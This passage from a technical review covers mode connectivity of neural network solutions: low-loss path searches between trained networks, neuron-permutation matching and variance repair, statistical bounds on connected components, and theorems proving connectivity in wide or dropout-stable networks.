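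Moving every layer at once works for LeNet5, a small convolutional network for MNIST, but fails for larger networks. The method therefore starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later layers in stages. The staging builds on a 2024 finding by Adilova and colleagues that two networks may have a high loss barrier between them when all their weights change together, but little or none when one layer changes at a time.

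For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, each round of retraining stops when the average loss over the last ten batches of images drops below 0.04, or after 200 steps. A full path has 35,000 rounds and takes at least the equivalent of 3,584 passes through the training data, compared with 30 passes to train each endpoint. Tian and colleagues tested the method with one component removed at a time. Without the staged movement of layers, the walk hit a barrier and stopped making progress. Without retraining, the loss exceeded 4, and without the variance correction it rose to about 0.2.

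The 2025 version of the study repeated the search 200 times for LeNet5, 40 times for ResNet18 and 10 times for a compact transformer that classifies images. The training loss stayed below 0.1 on all these paths. For ResNet18, the test loss rose along the paths because the retraining steps use only the training data. The method failed for ResNet18 networks trained with Adam and for VGG16 networks without batch normalisation, a step that standardises the values inside a network. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam do not always make the method fail, since it worked for the compact transformers, which were trained with the closely related AdamW.

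The 2026 version adds several newer image classifiers, including RegNet and EfficientNet. It also joins networks whose weights differ in size because they were trained with different amounts of weight decay. For these, a second procedure shrinks the network with the larger weights towards zero, retraining it along the way, until its layers have the same variance as the target's. The original procedure then completes the path.

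### Beyond image classification

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, applied the same method to a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 97). It is a classifier because it chooses one of 97 possible answers. Along the path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repetitions.

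Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to two networks that are not classifiers. One is a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by gradually removing noise. The other is NanoCLIP, a small model that matches photographs with captions. They changed the order in which they moved the layers to suit each design. In the diffusion model, they started with the outermost layers at both ends and worked inwards, and in NanoCLIP they alternated between the image and text halves. They also retrained with AdamW, because plain gradient descent often failed to bring the loss back down.

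Yao and colleagues joined one pair of diffusion models and one pair of NanoCLIP models. The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and below 0.09 for NanoCLIP, but these numbers are not comparable with each other or with a classifier's cross-entropy, because each model has a different loss function. At each of 41 points along the diffusion path, they also generated 1,000 images and scored how closely these resembled real ones. The intermediate networks generally produced worse images than the endpoints at almost the same training loss, so a low training loss along a path does not guarantee that the networks on it perform equally well.

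Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to satisfy differential equations rather than to classify. They found that these networks' loss landscapes shared many properties with those of image classifiers.

### Gaps between the points

A path must be continuous, but all these searches measure the loss at a finite number of points. This limitation matters most for Low-Loss Path Finding, because its output is a sequence of separate networks. Its main loss curves also average the loss over the last retraining steps, before the final rescaling, so they do not show the loss at the exact points on the path.

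Tian and colleagues therefore drew straight lines between consecutive points on a compact-transformer path and measured the loss at 50 places on each line. The loss stayed low throughout. Yao and colleagues used 20 places per line for NanoCLIP, and the highest loss increased by less than 5.3%. The path must also reach the target network, but the walk usually stops slightly short of it. For the diffusion model, the loss peaked at 0.038 on a straight line from a point near the end of the path to the target, compared with 0.034 on the path before it.

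These checks make a hidden barrier unlikely but do not exclude one. To rise by 0.1 and fall back within a gap of length 0.01, the loss would need a slope of at least 20 somewhere in the gap. A proof that the loss is never that steep would rule out such a spike, but Draxler and colleagues say they cannot bound the slope and rely on dense sampling instead.

### Low loss is not zero error

These low-loss paths may not stay in the solution set. As calculated earlier, a mean loss of 0.1 allows errors on about 14% of the training data. With extra tuning and computation, Tian and colleagues found a ResNet18 path on which the loss stays below 0.006. That still allows up to 432 errors among 50,000 images, and the loss would have to be about 430 times lower to rule out every error. The modular-addition path comes closer, but an accuracy just above 99.85% on all 9,409 sums would leave up to 14 wrong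 answers.

A path lies in the solution set if no network on it makes a training error, whatever the loss along the path. Scaling up the last layer can then lower the loss as far as needed, but it cannot remove an error. The number of training errors at each point is therefore better evidence about the solution set than a slightly lower maximum loss.

### Does repeated success mean "fully connected"?

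In the 2025 version of their study, Tian and colleagues concluded that the low-loss space is fully connected. In the 2026 version, they make a narrower claim, which they present as a plausible hypothesis: a low-loss path always exists between networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating the weights after each small batch of examples.

Let q be the probability that the search fails to find a low-loss path between a random pair of trained networks. The probability that it succeeds for all of n independent pairs is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is below 5% when q is more than about 3/n. So if the search succeeds for all n pairs, q is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

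Now suppose the low-loss set has several components, and training reaches them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Two separately trained networks are in the same component with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is at most the largest of the p's. A search can succeed only if both networks are in the same component, so the probability that they are is at least 1 − q. One component must therefore contain at least a fraction 1 − 3/n of the solutions that this training procedure finds.

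The table applies the exact form of this bound, 0.05^(1/n), treating every repetition as a new independent pair.

| Network | Successful pairs | Loss threshold | Minimum share in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 200 | 0.1 | 98.5% |
| ResNet18 | 40 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Compact transformer | 10 | 0.1 | 74% |
| Modular-addition transformer | 10 | 0.0015 | 74% |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 0.04 | 5% |
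| NanoCLIP | 1 | 0.09 | 5% |

The single successes for the diffusion model and NanoCLIP show that such paths can exist, but give almost no information about how common they are. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks per architecture, which gives a bound of about 72%, since nine of them had to land in the same component as the tenth. All these figures assume that the experimenters did not choose the pairs or leave out failures.

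The bounds for classifiers also imply that the main component includes, for every network in it, every reordering of the neurons within each layer. Standard training treats the neurons in a layer alike and draws their starting weights from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to find a solution or any reordering of it. If a component contains more than half of the trained solutions, applying the same reordering to every network in it gives a component with the same share. Two separate components cannot each contain more than half, so these must be the same one. Five successful pairs are enough to support this conclusion with 95% confidence, at the threshold of the paths. For the two-neuron networks, whose reorderings lie in separate components, a pair would fail to connect about half the time.

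None of this applies to solutions that training never finds. The calculation weights each component by how often training ends in it, regardless of its size. If the low-loss set had a million other components but training always ended in the same one, every search for a path could still succeed. Zhang and colleagues' narrow network, where AdamW and Muon end in different components, is a small example.

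Using other training procedures can widen the sample of solutions tested. Tian and colleagues joined two ResNet18 networks trained with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. This training gave sharper minima than usual, so small changes to the weights raised the loss more. They also joined networks trained with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. These experiments are evidence against each training recipe having its own component, but they cover few pairs of networks, and all of those networks were found by training.

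In their grokking paper, Tian and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that, for the modular-addition transformer, every point with a loss of at most 0.0015 belongs to one connected region. They define this region independently of the optimiser, so the conjecture also covers weights that no training run would reach. The ten successful repetitions cannot test the conjecture for those weights.

### When a search fails

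A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the method may have missed a path that exists. Freeman and Bruna make this point about their own algorithm, using an example network for which they argue that no path exists. It has two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, and must map each of three points in the plane to the next in a cycle. They tried to connect a trained network to a copy with two hidden neurons swapped. Part of the string reached a low error, but the error on one section stayed high however long the search ran. A slow search between two connected networks could look the same, so they treat repeated failures as suggestive but not as proof.

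Later experiments include cases where the search was at fault, because another method found a path of lower loss. Tian and colleagues ran AutoNEB on pairs drawn from nearly 40 compact transformers and chose one pair that it failed to join. Low-Loss Path Finding found a path between the same two networks on which training loss peaked at just under 0.3, lower than on any path AutoNEB found for them but still too high to count as a connection at the thresholds in the table. The difference was much larger on NanoCLIP, where AutoNEB's path reached a training loss of 6.69 and the layer-by-layer path stayed below 0.09.

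## Why do straight lines between solutions fail, and does reordering neurons repair them?

The low-loss paths in the previous section bend because the straight line between two separately trained networks usually passes through networks that have lost most of their accuracy. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the barrier on the line between networks A and B as

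max over t of { L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)] }

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and L can be the loss or the error rate. The part in square brackets interpolates linearly between the endpoint values, so a loss that changes at a constant rate along the line has no barrier. When the endpoints have equal loss, this is the same as subtracting their average. The peak is usually near the middle. Entezari and colleagues found that the value at the midpoint was within 0.0001 of the maximum in their experiments, so they measured only the midpoint, where the weights are the average of the two networks' weights.

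On CIFAR-10, the barrier in training error was about 0.90 for both VGG-16 and ResNet18, so the averaged network did no better than random guessing among ten classes. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons had a barrier of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.017 on MNIST. Adding layers raised the barrier sharply. Widening a shallow network raised the barrier until the network was about wide enough to fit the training data, then lowered it.

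### What averaging does to the neurons

Training doesn't make two networks with different starting weights use the same neuron for the same feature. The fifth neuron of a layer might respond to vertical edges in network A and to patches of green in network B. Averaging their weights gives a neuron that responds weakly to both. The next layer's weights are also averaged, and it no longer receives the signals that either network's weights were trained to use.

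Averaging also shrinks the signals. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, calculate by how much. In the first layer, each neuron of the averaged network receives exactly the mean of the inputs X₁ and X₂ that the corresponding neurons in A and B receive. If X₁ and X₂ each have variance v across the training images, and their correlation is ρ, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = v(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two identical neurons keeps all their variance, and averaging two uncorrelated ones loses half. Even with the best pairing, a typical correlation is about 0.4, which means a loss of 30%. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the measured losses build up with depth. In a 35-layer network, the variance was close to zero by the last layer, so the network gave almost the same output for every image.

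### Networks that share their early training

The error stays low along some straight lines between solutions. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and different random image distortions. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

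With k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights. That was enough for a small network on MNIST, but for every larger network the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. A short period of shared training removed the barrier:

| Network | Data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
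| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use test error. Training error gave the same results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the barrier in training error disappeared later for ResNet-50 and did not disappear for Inception-v3 within the range tested. Copies split later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with full-length training after the split, and the results barely changed.

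The finding applies only to networks trained from copies of the same partly trained network, which are a very small sample of the solution set. The 2-point margin also allows about 1,000 extra errors on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that mismatched neurons are also the main obstacle between independently trained networks. Informally, they propose that if the networks are wide enough, the neurons of most solutions found by SGD can be reordered so that the straight line between any two has no barrier. They leave out rescaling, the other well-known symmetry of ReLU networks, because SGD tends to balance the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights but is equally likely to produce any ordering.

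Their theorem covers only untrained networks with one wide hidden layer. For trained networks, their main evidence is indirect. Across more than 3,000 networks, they found that the barriers between independently trained solutions were similar to those between random reorderings of a single solution. This is what we would expect if independent solutions were roughly reorderings of one another. For deep networks, however, the similarity is weak evidence, because both kinds of barrier are already at the level of random guessing.

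A direct test has to find a good reordering of the neurons, and trying them all is impossible. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible reorderings for a ResNet50.

### Matching neurons as an assignment problem

The fastest of their three methods, weight matching, looks for the reordering of B's neurons that brings B closest to A in weight space. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights.

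For one layer, the method scores the similarity of each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, by multiplying their corresponding incoming weights, doing the same for their outgoing weights, and adding up all the products. It then matches the neurons one-to-one so that the total score is as high as possible. This is the assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly without trying every pairing.

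For example, suppose A's two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), B's have (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2), and all outgoing weights are equal. Keeping B's order gives a total incoming score of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while swapping its neurons gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so the method swaps them.

Deeper networks are harder to align because reordering one layer changes the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best reordering of all layers at once is NP-hard when there are at least two hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. One of their methods therefore solves the assignment problem for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers until the ordering stops changing. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. A second method matches neurons by their activity on training images. A third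 trains the reordering directly to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, which gives the best results but is much slower.

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for very wide ResNets but not for networks of standard width. Removing it took about 32 times the standard width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. On ImageNet, matching lowered the loss barrier by 67%. Wang and colleagues write that barriers "vanish" once permutation is factored out, which is true for the wide networks but not on ImageNet.

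Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, found the same dependence on width in fully connected networks, where reordering eliminated the barrier in wide networks but not in narrow ones. They could not tell whether the narrow solutions differed by more than the order of their neurons or their search had missed a better reordering. Extra width may not always lower the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu show that for networks with one hidden ReLU layer that learn to imitate another network, the barrier after reordering follows a double descent, falling, rising and falling again as the width grows.

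### Restoring the lost variance

Jordan and colleagues correct the shrinking signals by rescaling and shifting the input to each neuron of the averaged network after matching. This sets the input's mean and standard deviation to the averages of their values in A and B. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the correction cut the error barrier from 76 percentage points, roughly the network's whole accuracy, to 20. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the barrier by 90%, to 1.5 points.

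The corrected networks lie on a curve rather than on the straight line. The rescaling can be absorbed into the weights and biases, but its size varies with t, from zero at both ends to a maximum near the middle. The corrected networks' low error is therefore evidence for an ordinary curved path, and on ImageNet even that path has a substantial barrier.

### A path to a copy is not a path to the original

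Let B′ be the reordered copy of B. If the line from A to B′ stays in the solution set, then A and B′ are in the same component. This gives no path from A to B unless B and B′ are also connected.

The solution set of the two-neuron network from earlier has two components, which are reordered copies of each other. If we match any two solutions by putting the neuron for positive inputs first in both, the straight line between them stays in the solution set. The permutation conjecture therefore holds exactly for this network, even though its solution set is disconnected. Similarly, perfect matching could be possible in a wider network even if its solution set had as many components as there are orderings of the neurons.

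Connecting B to B′ requires a separate argument. For most trained networks, the previous section's path searches, which were done without matching neurons, provide one at the loss threshold of those paths.

The formal version of the conjecture would also be enough to connect the original networks. Under this version, there is a set containing nearly all trained solutions, and the neurons of any network A in the set can be reordered to give a single network A′ that has a straight line of low loss to every network in the set, including A itself. For any other network B in the set, going from A to A′ to B therefore gives a low-loss path of two straight segments. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) point out this consequence in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, and note that people often misquote the formal version as a weaker claim.

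### Can one reordering serve many networks?

Matching experiments usually align two networks at a time, so they test what Sharma and colleagues call weak linear connectivity. This means that each pair has some reordering for which the loss stays low along the line between them, but network A may need one reordering to match B and another to match C. Under strong linear connectivity, each network has a single reordering that works for every pair. This is much closer to the picture of a single basin, and merging three or more networks depends on it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence supports only the weak form.

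Their own experiments give some support to the strong form. They reordered the neurons of two networks to match an unrelated third and found that this lowered the barrier between the first two, especially in wider networks. They conjecture that the strong form holds when networks are wide enough.

They also found that a single reordering of the neurons can match two networks throughout training, giving low error barriers between their partly trained versions at each stage. Ainsworth and colleagues had been unable to find low-error straight lines between networks early in training, so a matching search can fail even when a suitable reordering exists.

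Crisostomi describes C²M³, a method that maps every network into one shared arrangement of neurons. Matching network A to B and then B to C therefore always agrees with matching A directly to C, which separate pairwise matchings do not guarantee. This consistency alone does not ensure low loss along the lines between networks, so the barriers still have to be measured.

### Very wide networks without reordering

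*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged the weights of independently trained networks without first reordering their neurons to match, and found that the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width. The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, measured on test data, for networks 16 or 32 times the standard width.

| Network and data | Accuracy lost, unmatched (points) | Accuracy lost, matched (points) | Loss barrier, unmatched | Loss barrier, matched |
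|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Matching did worse in three of the four settings, but each figure averages only three merges, which varied widely. The low barriers without matching matter more here, because they concern lines between the original networks rather than a line to a reordered copy. The merged networks also stayed accurate when Ito and colleagues randomly shuffled the neurons before merging.

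Their explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble. Let z_A and z_B be the activity in one layer of the two networks, and W_A and W_B the weights leading to the next layer. If the averaged network's activity is proportional to z_A + z_B, its next layer receives a multiple of

(W_A + W_B)(z_A + z_B) = W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A

The first two terms are the signals that A and B would have produced separately. The last two are interference, and they nearly vanish if each network's weights barely respond to the other's activity. Ito and colleagues attribute this to low-rank weights, which use only a few of the directions available in a wide layer. When they weakened the weight decay, which raises the rank, the effect disappeared.

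If the interference vanishes and ReLU acts on the combined signal as it does on the parts, the averaged network with ℓ layers has scores

(1/2)^ℓ × (scores of A + scores of B)

The factor shrinks the scores, which raises the cross-entropy loss without changing any prediction. The loss barriers in the table are therefore low only after Ito and colleagues multiply the scores by a suitable constant. Multiplying the scores is equivalent to scaling up the last layer, so the low-loss networks are slightly off the straight line.

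Training error does not require this correction. If A and B both give an example's correct class the highest score, so does any sum of their scores with positive weights. If the formula were exact, every network on the line between A and B would produce such a sum, so the entire line would be in the solution set. The formula is a close approximation in the widest networks, but the accuracy losses in the table show that it is not exact.

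### Barriers that reordering cannot remove

Rescaling a neuron can create a barrier on the straight line between two networks that compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weight by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. But halfway along the line from the old weights to the new ones, that contribution is (2 + c + 1/c)/4 times the original. This factor is 25.5 at c = 100 and grows without limit as c increases. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that under squared loss the barrier between two exact solutions can be arbitrarily high, even when both are in the same connected component. Under further conditions, the barrier stays arbitrarily high even after the best reordering of the neurons in the last hidden layer.

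Changes in the scores matter less for classification, because predictions stay correct when all the scores grow by the same factor. This happens if every neuron in the last hidden layer has the same c and there is no output bias. Unequal values of c can cause errors. Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and −2 to an output that should be positive. Rescaling only the second neuron by c = 100 leaves the output at 1, but at the midpoint between the original and rescaled weights, that neuron contributes −51 and the output is −48.

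Attention layers in transformers cause a similar problem. They multiply pairs of matrices together, and the product stays the same if one matrix is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. Zhao and colleagues prove that the straight line between two pairs with the same product can stray arbitrarily far from the set of pairs with that product. Matching neurons cannot generally undo such a transformation. Straight lines between transformers also fail in practice. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Juneja and colleagues on language models that had barriers between them and generalised in different ways.

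Zhao and colleagues also show that limiting the size of the weights limits the barriers that rescaling can cause, and suggest that training rarely reaches the extreme cases. Ainsworth and colleagues make a similar point with hand-constructed solutions for which no reordering gives a low line. Matching therefore gives low lines between networks that training finds, but not between every pair of solutions.

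### Two segments instead of one

In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues remove the rescaling symmetry before comparing networks. They scale each hidden neuron's incoming weights to length 1, adjust its outgoing weights to compensate, and then match neurons between the networks. The shortest path between two such networks follows arcs on spheres instead of a straight line. They measure training error, so their results apply directly to the solution set.

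They also sampled a wider range of solutions than most studies. Besides ordinary SGD, they used a method that finds unusually flat solutions, where small changes to the weights cause few errors. They also used a deliberately bad initialisation that leads to sharp solutions with poor test accuracy. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, even the flattest solutions had a barrier of around 20% training error on the direct path between them.

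Adding one bend to the path removed nearly all of the barrier. Pittorino and colleagues trained the midpoint of the direct path for 300 passes through the data, then connected the result to both endpoints. For VGG-16, the barrier was then below 0.1%, or at most about 50 errors among 50,000 images, for every combination of flat, ordinary and sharp solutions. They tested five pairs for each combination, and the endpoints had less than 1% training error.

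The normalisation doesn't weaken the argument for connectedness, because a network can be rescaled gradually without changing its predictions. The matching does weaken it, because these paths end at a reordered copy of the second solution instead of the solution itself. Pittorino and colleagues also tried two-segment paths without matching, using a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. The barriers were much lower than on straight lines, but some remained between sharp solutions and the other two kinds.

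### One centre for many solutions

The same middle point can sometimes work for two-segment paths between many networks. Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, use the term star-shaped connectivity for the case where a single solution, the centre, is connected to every network in a given collection by a straight line along which the loss stays low. Any two networks in the collection are then connected through the centre, without reordering their neurons.

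They prove that such centres exist for a network with one hidden ReLU layer that learns to reproduce a smaller "teacher" network exactly. The teacher has M neurons whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other, the student has m neurons, and all outgoing weights are fixed at 1. In any exact solution, each student neuron is either zero or aligned with one of the teacher's neurons. The loss stays at zero along the straight line between two solutions only if, at every position in the layer, their two neurons are aligned with the same teacher neuron or at least one of them is zero.

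A centre for A and B has a copy of each teacher neuron at a position where A and B are both aligned with that neuron, and zeros at all other positions. If the two solutions are drawn uniformly at random, they are both aligned with a given teacher neuron at a given position with probability 1/M², so a wide enough student almost certainly has such a position for every teacher neuron. For k solutions, the probability falls to 1/M^k. With M = 4, the paper's bound guarantees a centre with 95% probability at a width of 76 for two solutions and about 4,500 for five.

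Trained networks are not uniform samples, and in Lin and colleagues' runs a few neurons did most of the computation. Lin and colleagues prove that when m is at least 2M − 1, a path of at most four straight segments connects any two exact solutions, however unusual. The whole set of exact solutions is therefore connected, although this result is for regression on a continuous range of inputs.

In practical networks, they search for a centre by training it to minimise the average loss at random points on the lines from it to all the chosen networks. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the star-shaped picture for finite collections of trained networks. The solutions of the spherical perceptron, a much simpler model, form a similar star shape.

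Two solutions in a connected set need not share a centre, a point joined to both by straight lines within the set. Lin and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one input, four hidden neurons and one output, which must satisfy a·b = 1, where a holds the incoming weights and b the outgoing ones. Two solutions are a = b = (1, 0, 0, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0, 0, 0). The line from the first to a centre (a\*, b\*) stays in the set only if the first entries of a\* and b\* add up to 2, and the line from the second only if they add up to −2. No centre can satisfy both conditions, although a path of three straight segments joins the two solutions. If the network only has to classify x = 1 as positive, the requirement relaxes to a·b > 0, and a\* = b\* = (0, 1, 0, 0) is a centre for both.

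## What has been proved about wide networks?

Searches for low-loss paths test one pair of trained networks at a time. A theorem can cover every pair of points in a low-loss set, including points that training never reaches, but the main such theorems require a layer with more neurons than there are training examples. Other theorems apply to narrower networks but only show that solutions with particular properties are connected. Below, P is the number of training examples and m is the width of a hidden layer.

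### A layer wider than the training set

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that the low-loss set is connected at every threshold when the first hidden layer has at least 2P neurons. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced this to P + 1. The 2021 theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth under four conditions:

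- The training inputs are all different.
- The widths strictly decrease from the second hidden layer to the output.
- The activation function is strictly increasing or decreasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, meets this condition, but ReLU does not. A further condition rules out linear functions.
- The loss is a convex function of the network's outputs, as cross-entropy and squared loss are. On a straight line between two sets of outputs, a convex loss never exceeds the higher of its two end values.

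Because the theorem holds at every threshold, any two networks can be joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses. With cross-entropy and a threshold below (ln 2)/P, the theorem implies that the solution set is connected.

The proof treats each first-layer neuron as a list of P numbers, its outputs on the training examples. At most P such lists can be linearly independent, so among P + 1 neurons at least one is redundant: its list is a weighted sum of the others. To join network A to network B, Nguyen first adjusts both, without changing their outputs, until each has P independent lists. The path then replaces A's first layer one neuron at a time:

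1. Transfer a redundant neuron's outgoing weights to the other neurons, in the proportions that keep every training output constant. The neuron is now idle.
2. Give the idle neuron the incoming weights of the neuron due for replacement, then transfer that neuron's outgoing weights to it.
3. The replaced neuron is now idle, so its incoming weights can move freely to their values in B.

Once the first layers of A and B match, networks with one hidden layer differ only in their output weights, which can move in a straight line from A's values to B's. The training outputs then also move in a straight line, and the loss stays low because it is convex in the outputs. This argument doesn't require inverting the activation function, so with one hidden layer it also works for ReLU.

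In deeper networks, the second layer's weights can produce any desired final outputs because the first layer's lists are independent. Nguyen finds these weights by calculating backwards from the output. The path changes the weights above the second layer from A's values to B's, continuously re-solving for the second layer's weights to hold the outputs constant. It then moves the outputs in a straight line to a target with a loss no higher than either network's, where a similar path from B meets it. The backward calculation requires an invertible activation function, so it doesn't work with ReLU. For deep ReLU networks, the proof in Nguyen's 2019 paper requires 2P neurons in every hidden layer.

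That paper also has a weaker result for networks in which one layer, at any depth, has only P neurons and the layers after it decrease in width. From any starting weights, some path leads to losses arbitrarily close to the minimum without the loss ever increasing. The low-loss set may still have several components, each reaching equally low losses.

### Counterexamples at smaller widths

Nguyen's 2021 paper shows that P neurons are not always enough to connect all exact solutions. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of m ≤ P neurons fits its targets exactly, and m of the target vectors are linearly independent. The neurons' outputs on those m examples form a square matrix, which must be invertible in every exact solution. Swapping two neurons reverses the sign of its determinant, so no path of exact solutions joins a network to its swapped copy. But m independent target vectors require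 at least m outputs. A ten-class network would therefore need ten or fewer hidden neurons, so the result does not cover classifiers of ordinary width.

*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample for networks with a single output. For any width m, it constructs a dataset that two ReLU neurons can fit, but on which the exact solutions of an m-neuron network are disconnected. One solution uses two neurons, with one positive and one negative outgoing weight. Another uses all m neurons, with only positive outgoing weights. Any path between them passes through a point where one outgoing weight is zero and none is negative, and no such network fits the data. The two solutions remain disconnected even if their neurons are reordered.

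The dataset has more than three times as many examples as the network has neurons, so the result does not contradict Nguyen's theorem, but it rules out any guarantee based only on having many more neurons than the task requires. Like Nguyen's counterexample, it concerns exact numerical targets, not class labels.

### Letting half the neurons do the work

Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore look for a property of trained solutions that would explain why the path searches succeeded. They call a network ε-dropout stable if one can switch off at least half the neurons in each hidden layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. In deeper networks, this must also be possible when only the layers from any given layer upwards lose neurons. The property is named after dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, but a network can have it without being trained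 that way.

For one hidden layer, the path between two dropout-stable networks A and B has five stages:

1. Shrink the outgoing weights of A's dispensable half to zero while rescaling those of its working half. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it stays at or below A's loss plus ε.
2. Overwrite the idle half's incoming weights with those of B's working half. The outputs do not change.
3. Fade out the outgoing weights of A's neurons while fading in those of B's. By convexity, the loss stays at or below the higher of the two reduced networks' losses.
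4. Use A's idle neurons as spare places to move B's neurons into their original positions.
5. Reverse stage 1 for B.

The loss on this path never exceeds the higher endpoint's loss by more than ε, and the path ends at B itself, not at a reordered copy of B. In deeper networks, the construction starts at the last hidden layer and works backward, and the number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth.

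Noise stability is a stronger property. A network has it if small random errors in a hidden layer cause only small changes in the activity of every later layer, including the final output. A path of ten segments connects two noise-stable solutions, however deep the network is. The bound on the rise in loss along the path is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, if the other measures of stability stay the same.

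Kuditipudi and colleagues trained two VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 with dropout and joined them with a path of this kind. The training loss stayed fairly low along the path, while on the straight line between the networks it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%. Networks trained without dropout were similarly stable except in the first few layers.

### Why SGD might leave neurons to spare

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, derive dropout stability from the training process. Their network with one hidden layer outputs the average of its neurons' contributions:

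f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

In a very wide network, no single neuron affects this average much, so each neuron responds to the average and hardly at all to any other individual neuron. After training, the neurons therefore resemble independent draws from one distribution. Removing half of them, like halving the sample in an opinion poll, changes the average very little. If M neurons remain, the loss changes by at most a constant times √(log M / M), plus a term that vanishes as SGD's steps become smaller.

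A path of seven straight segments therefore connects two SGD solutions, even if they come from different data samples, starting distributions and lengths of training. Along this path, the loss exceeds the loss at the higher endpoint by at most a constant times √(log m / m), plus the same kind of step-size term. Quadrupling the width m roughly halves the width term, but the term stays above zero at any finite width.

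The proof assumes squared loss and SGD that uses each example only once. It bounds the expected loss on new data, so it does not directly describe the training-loss set or the solution set. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the cube of the training time. For networks with at least three hidden layers, Shevchenko and Mondelli keep the first and last layers at their random starting values and require the width to be much larger than the number of inputs, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

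Their experiments drop several of these assumptions by training every layer with cross-entropy. At width 3,200, removing half the neurons raised the test error on MNIST from under 2% to about 3%. On CIFAR-10, where the inputs were features from a pretrained VGG-16 instead of raw images, it rose from under 14% to under 16%. The training loss of these CIFAR-10 networks levelled off at 0.415, well above the thresholds used in most path searches. Even at width 12,800, removing half of each layer raised a four-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 percentage points.

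### Retraining instead of rescaling

Dropout stability often fails at ordinary widths. In *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) replace it with a milder condition. For each hidden layer, they feed the outputs of at least half the neurons into a new subnetwork, which occupies the neurons left over in the later layers. They can train this subnetwork freely, whereas dropout stability only allows rescaling of the existing weights. They also train one subnetwork on the raw inputs. If all these subnetworks reach a low loss for both solutions, a low-loss path joins the solutions.

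The path works as before. Idle neurons can hold the new subnetwork without affecting the output, and the output weights can then move in a straight line to values that use it.

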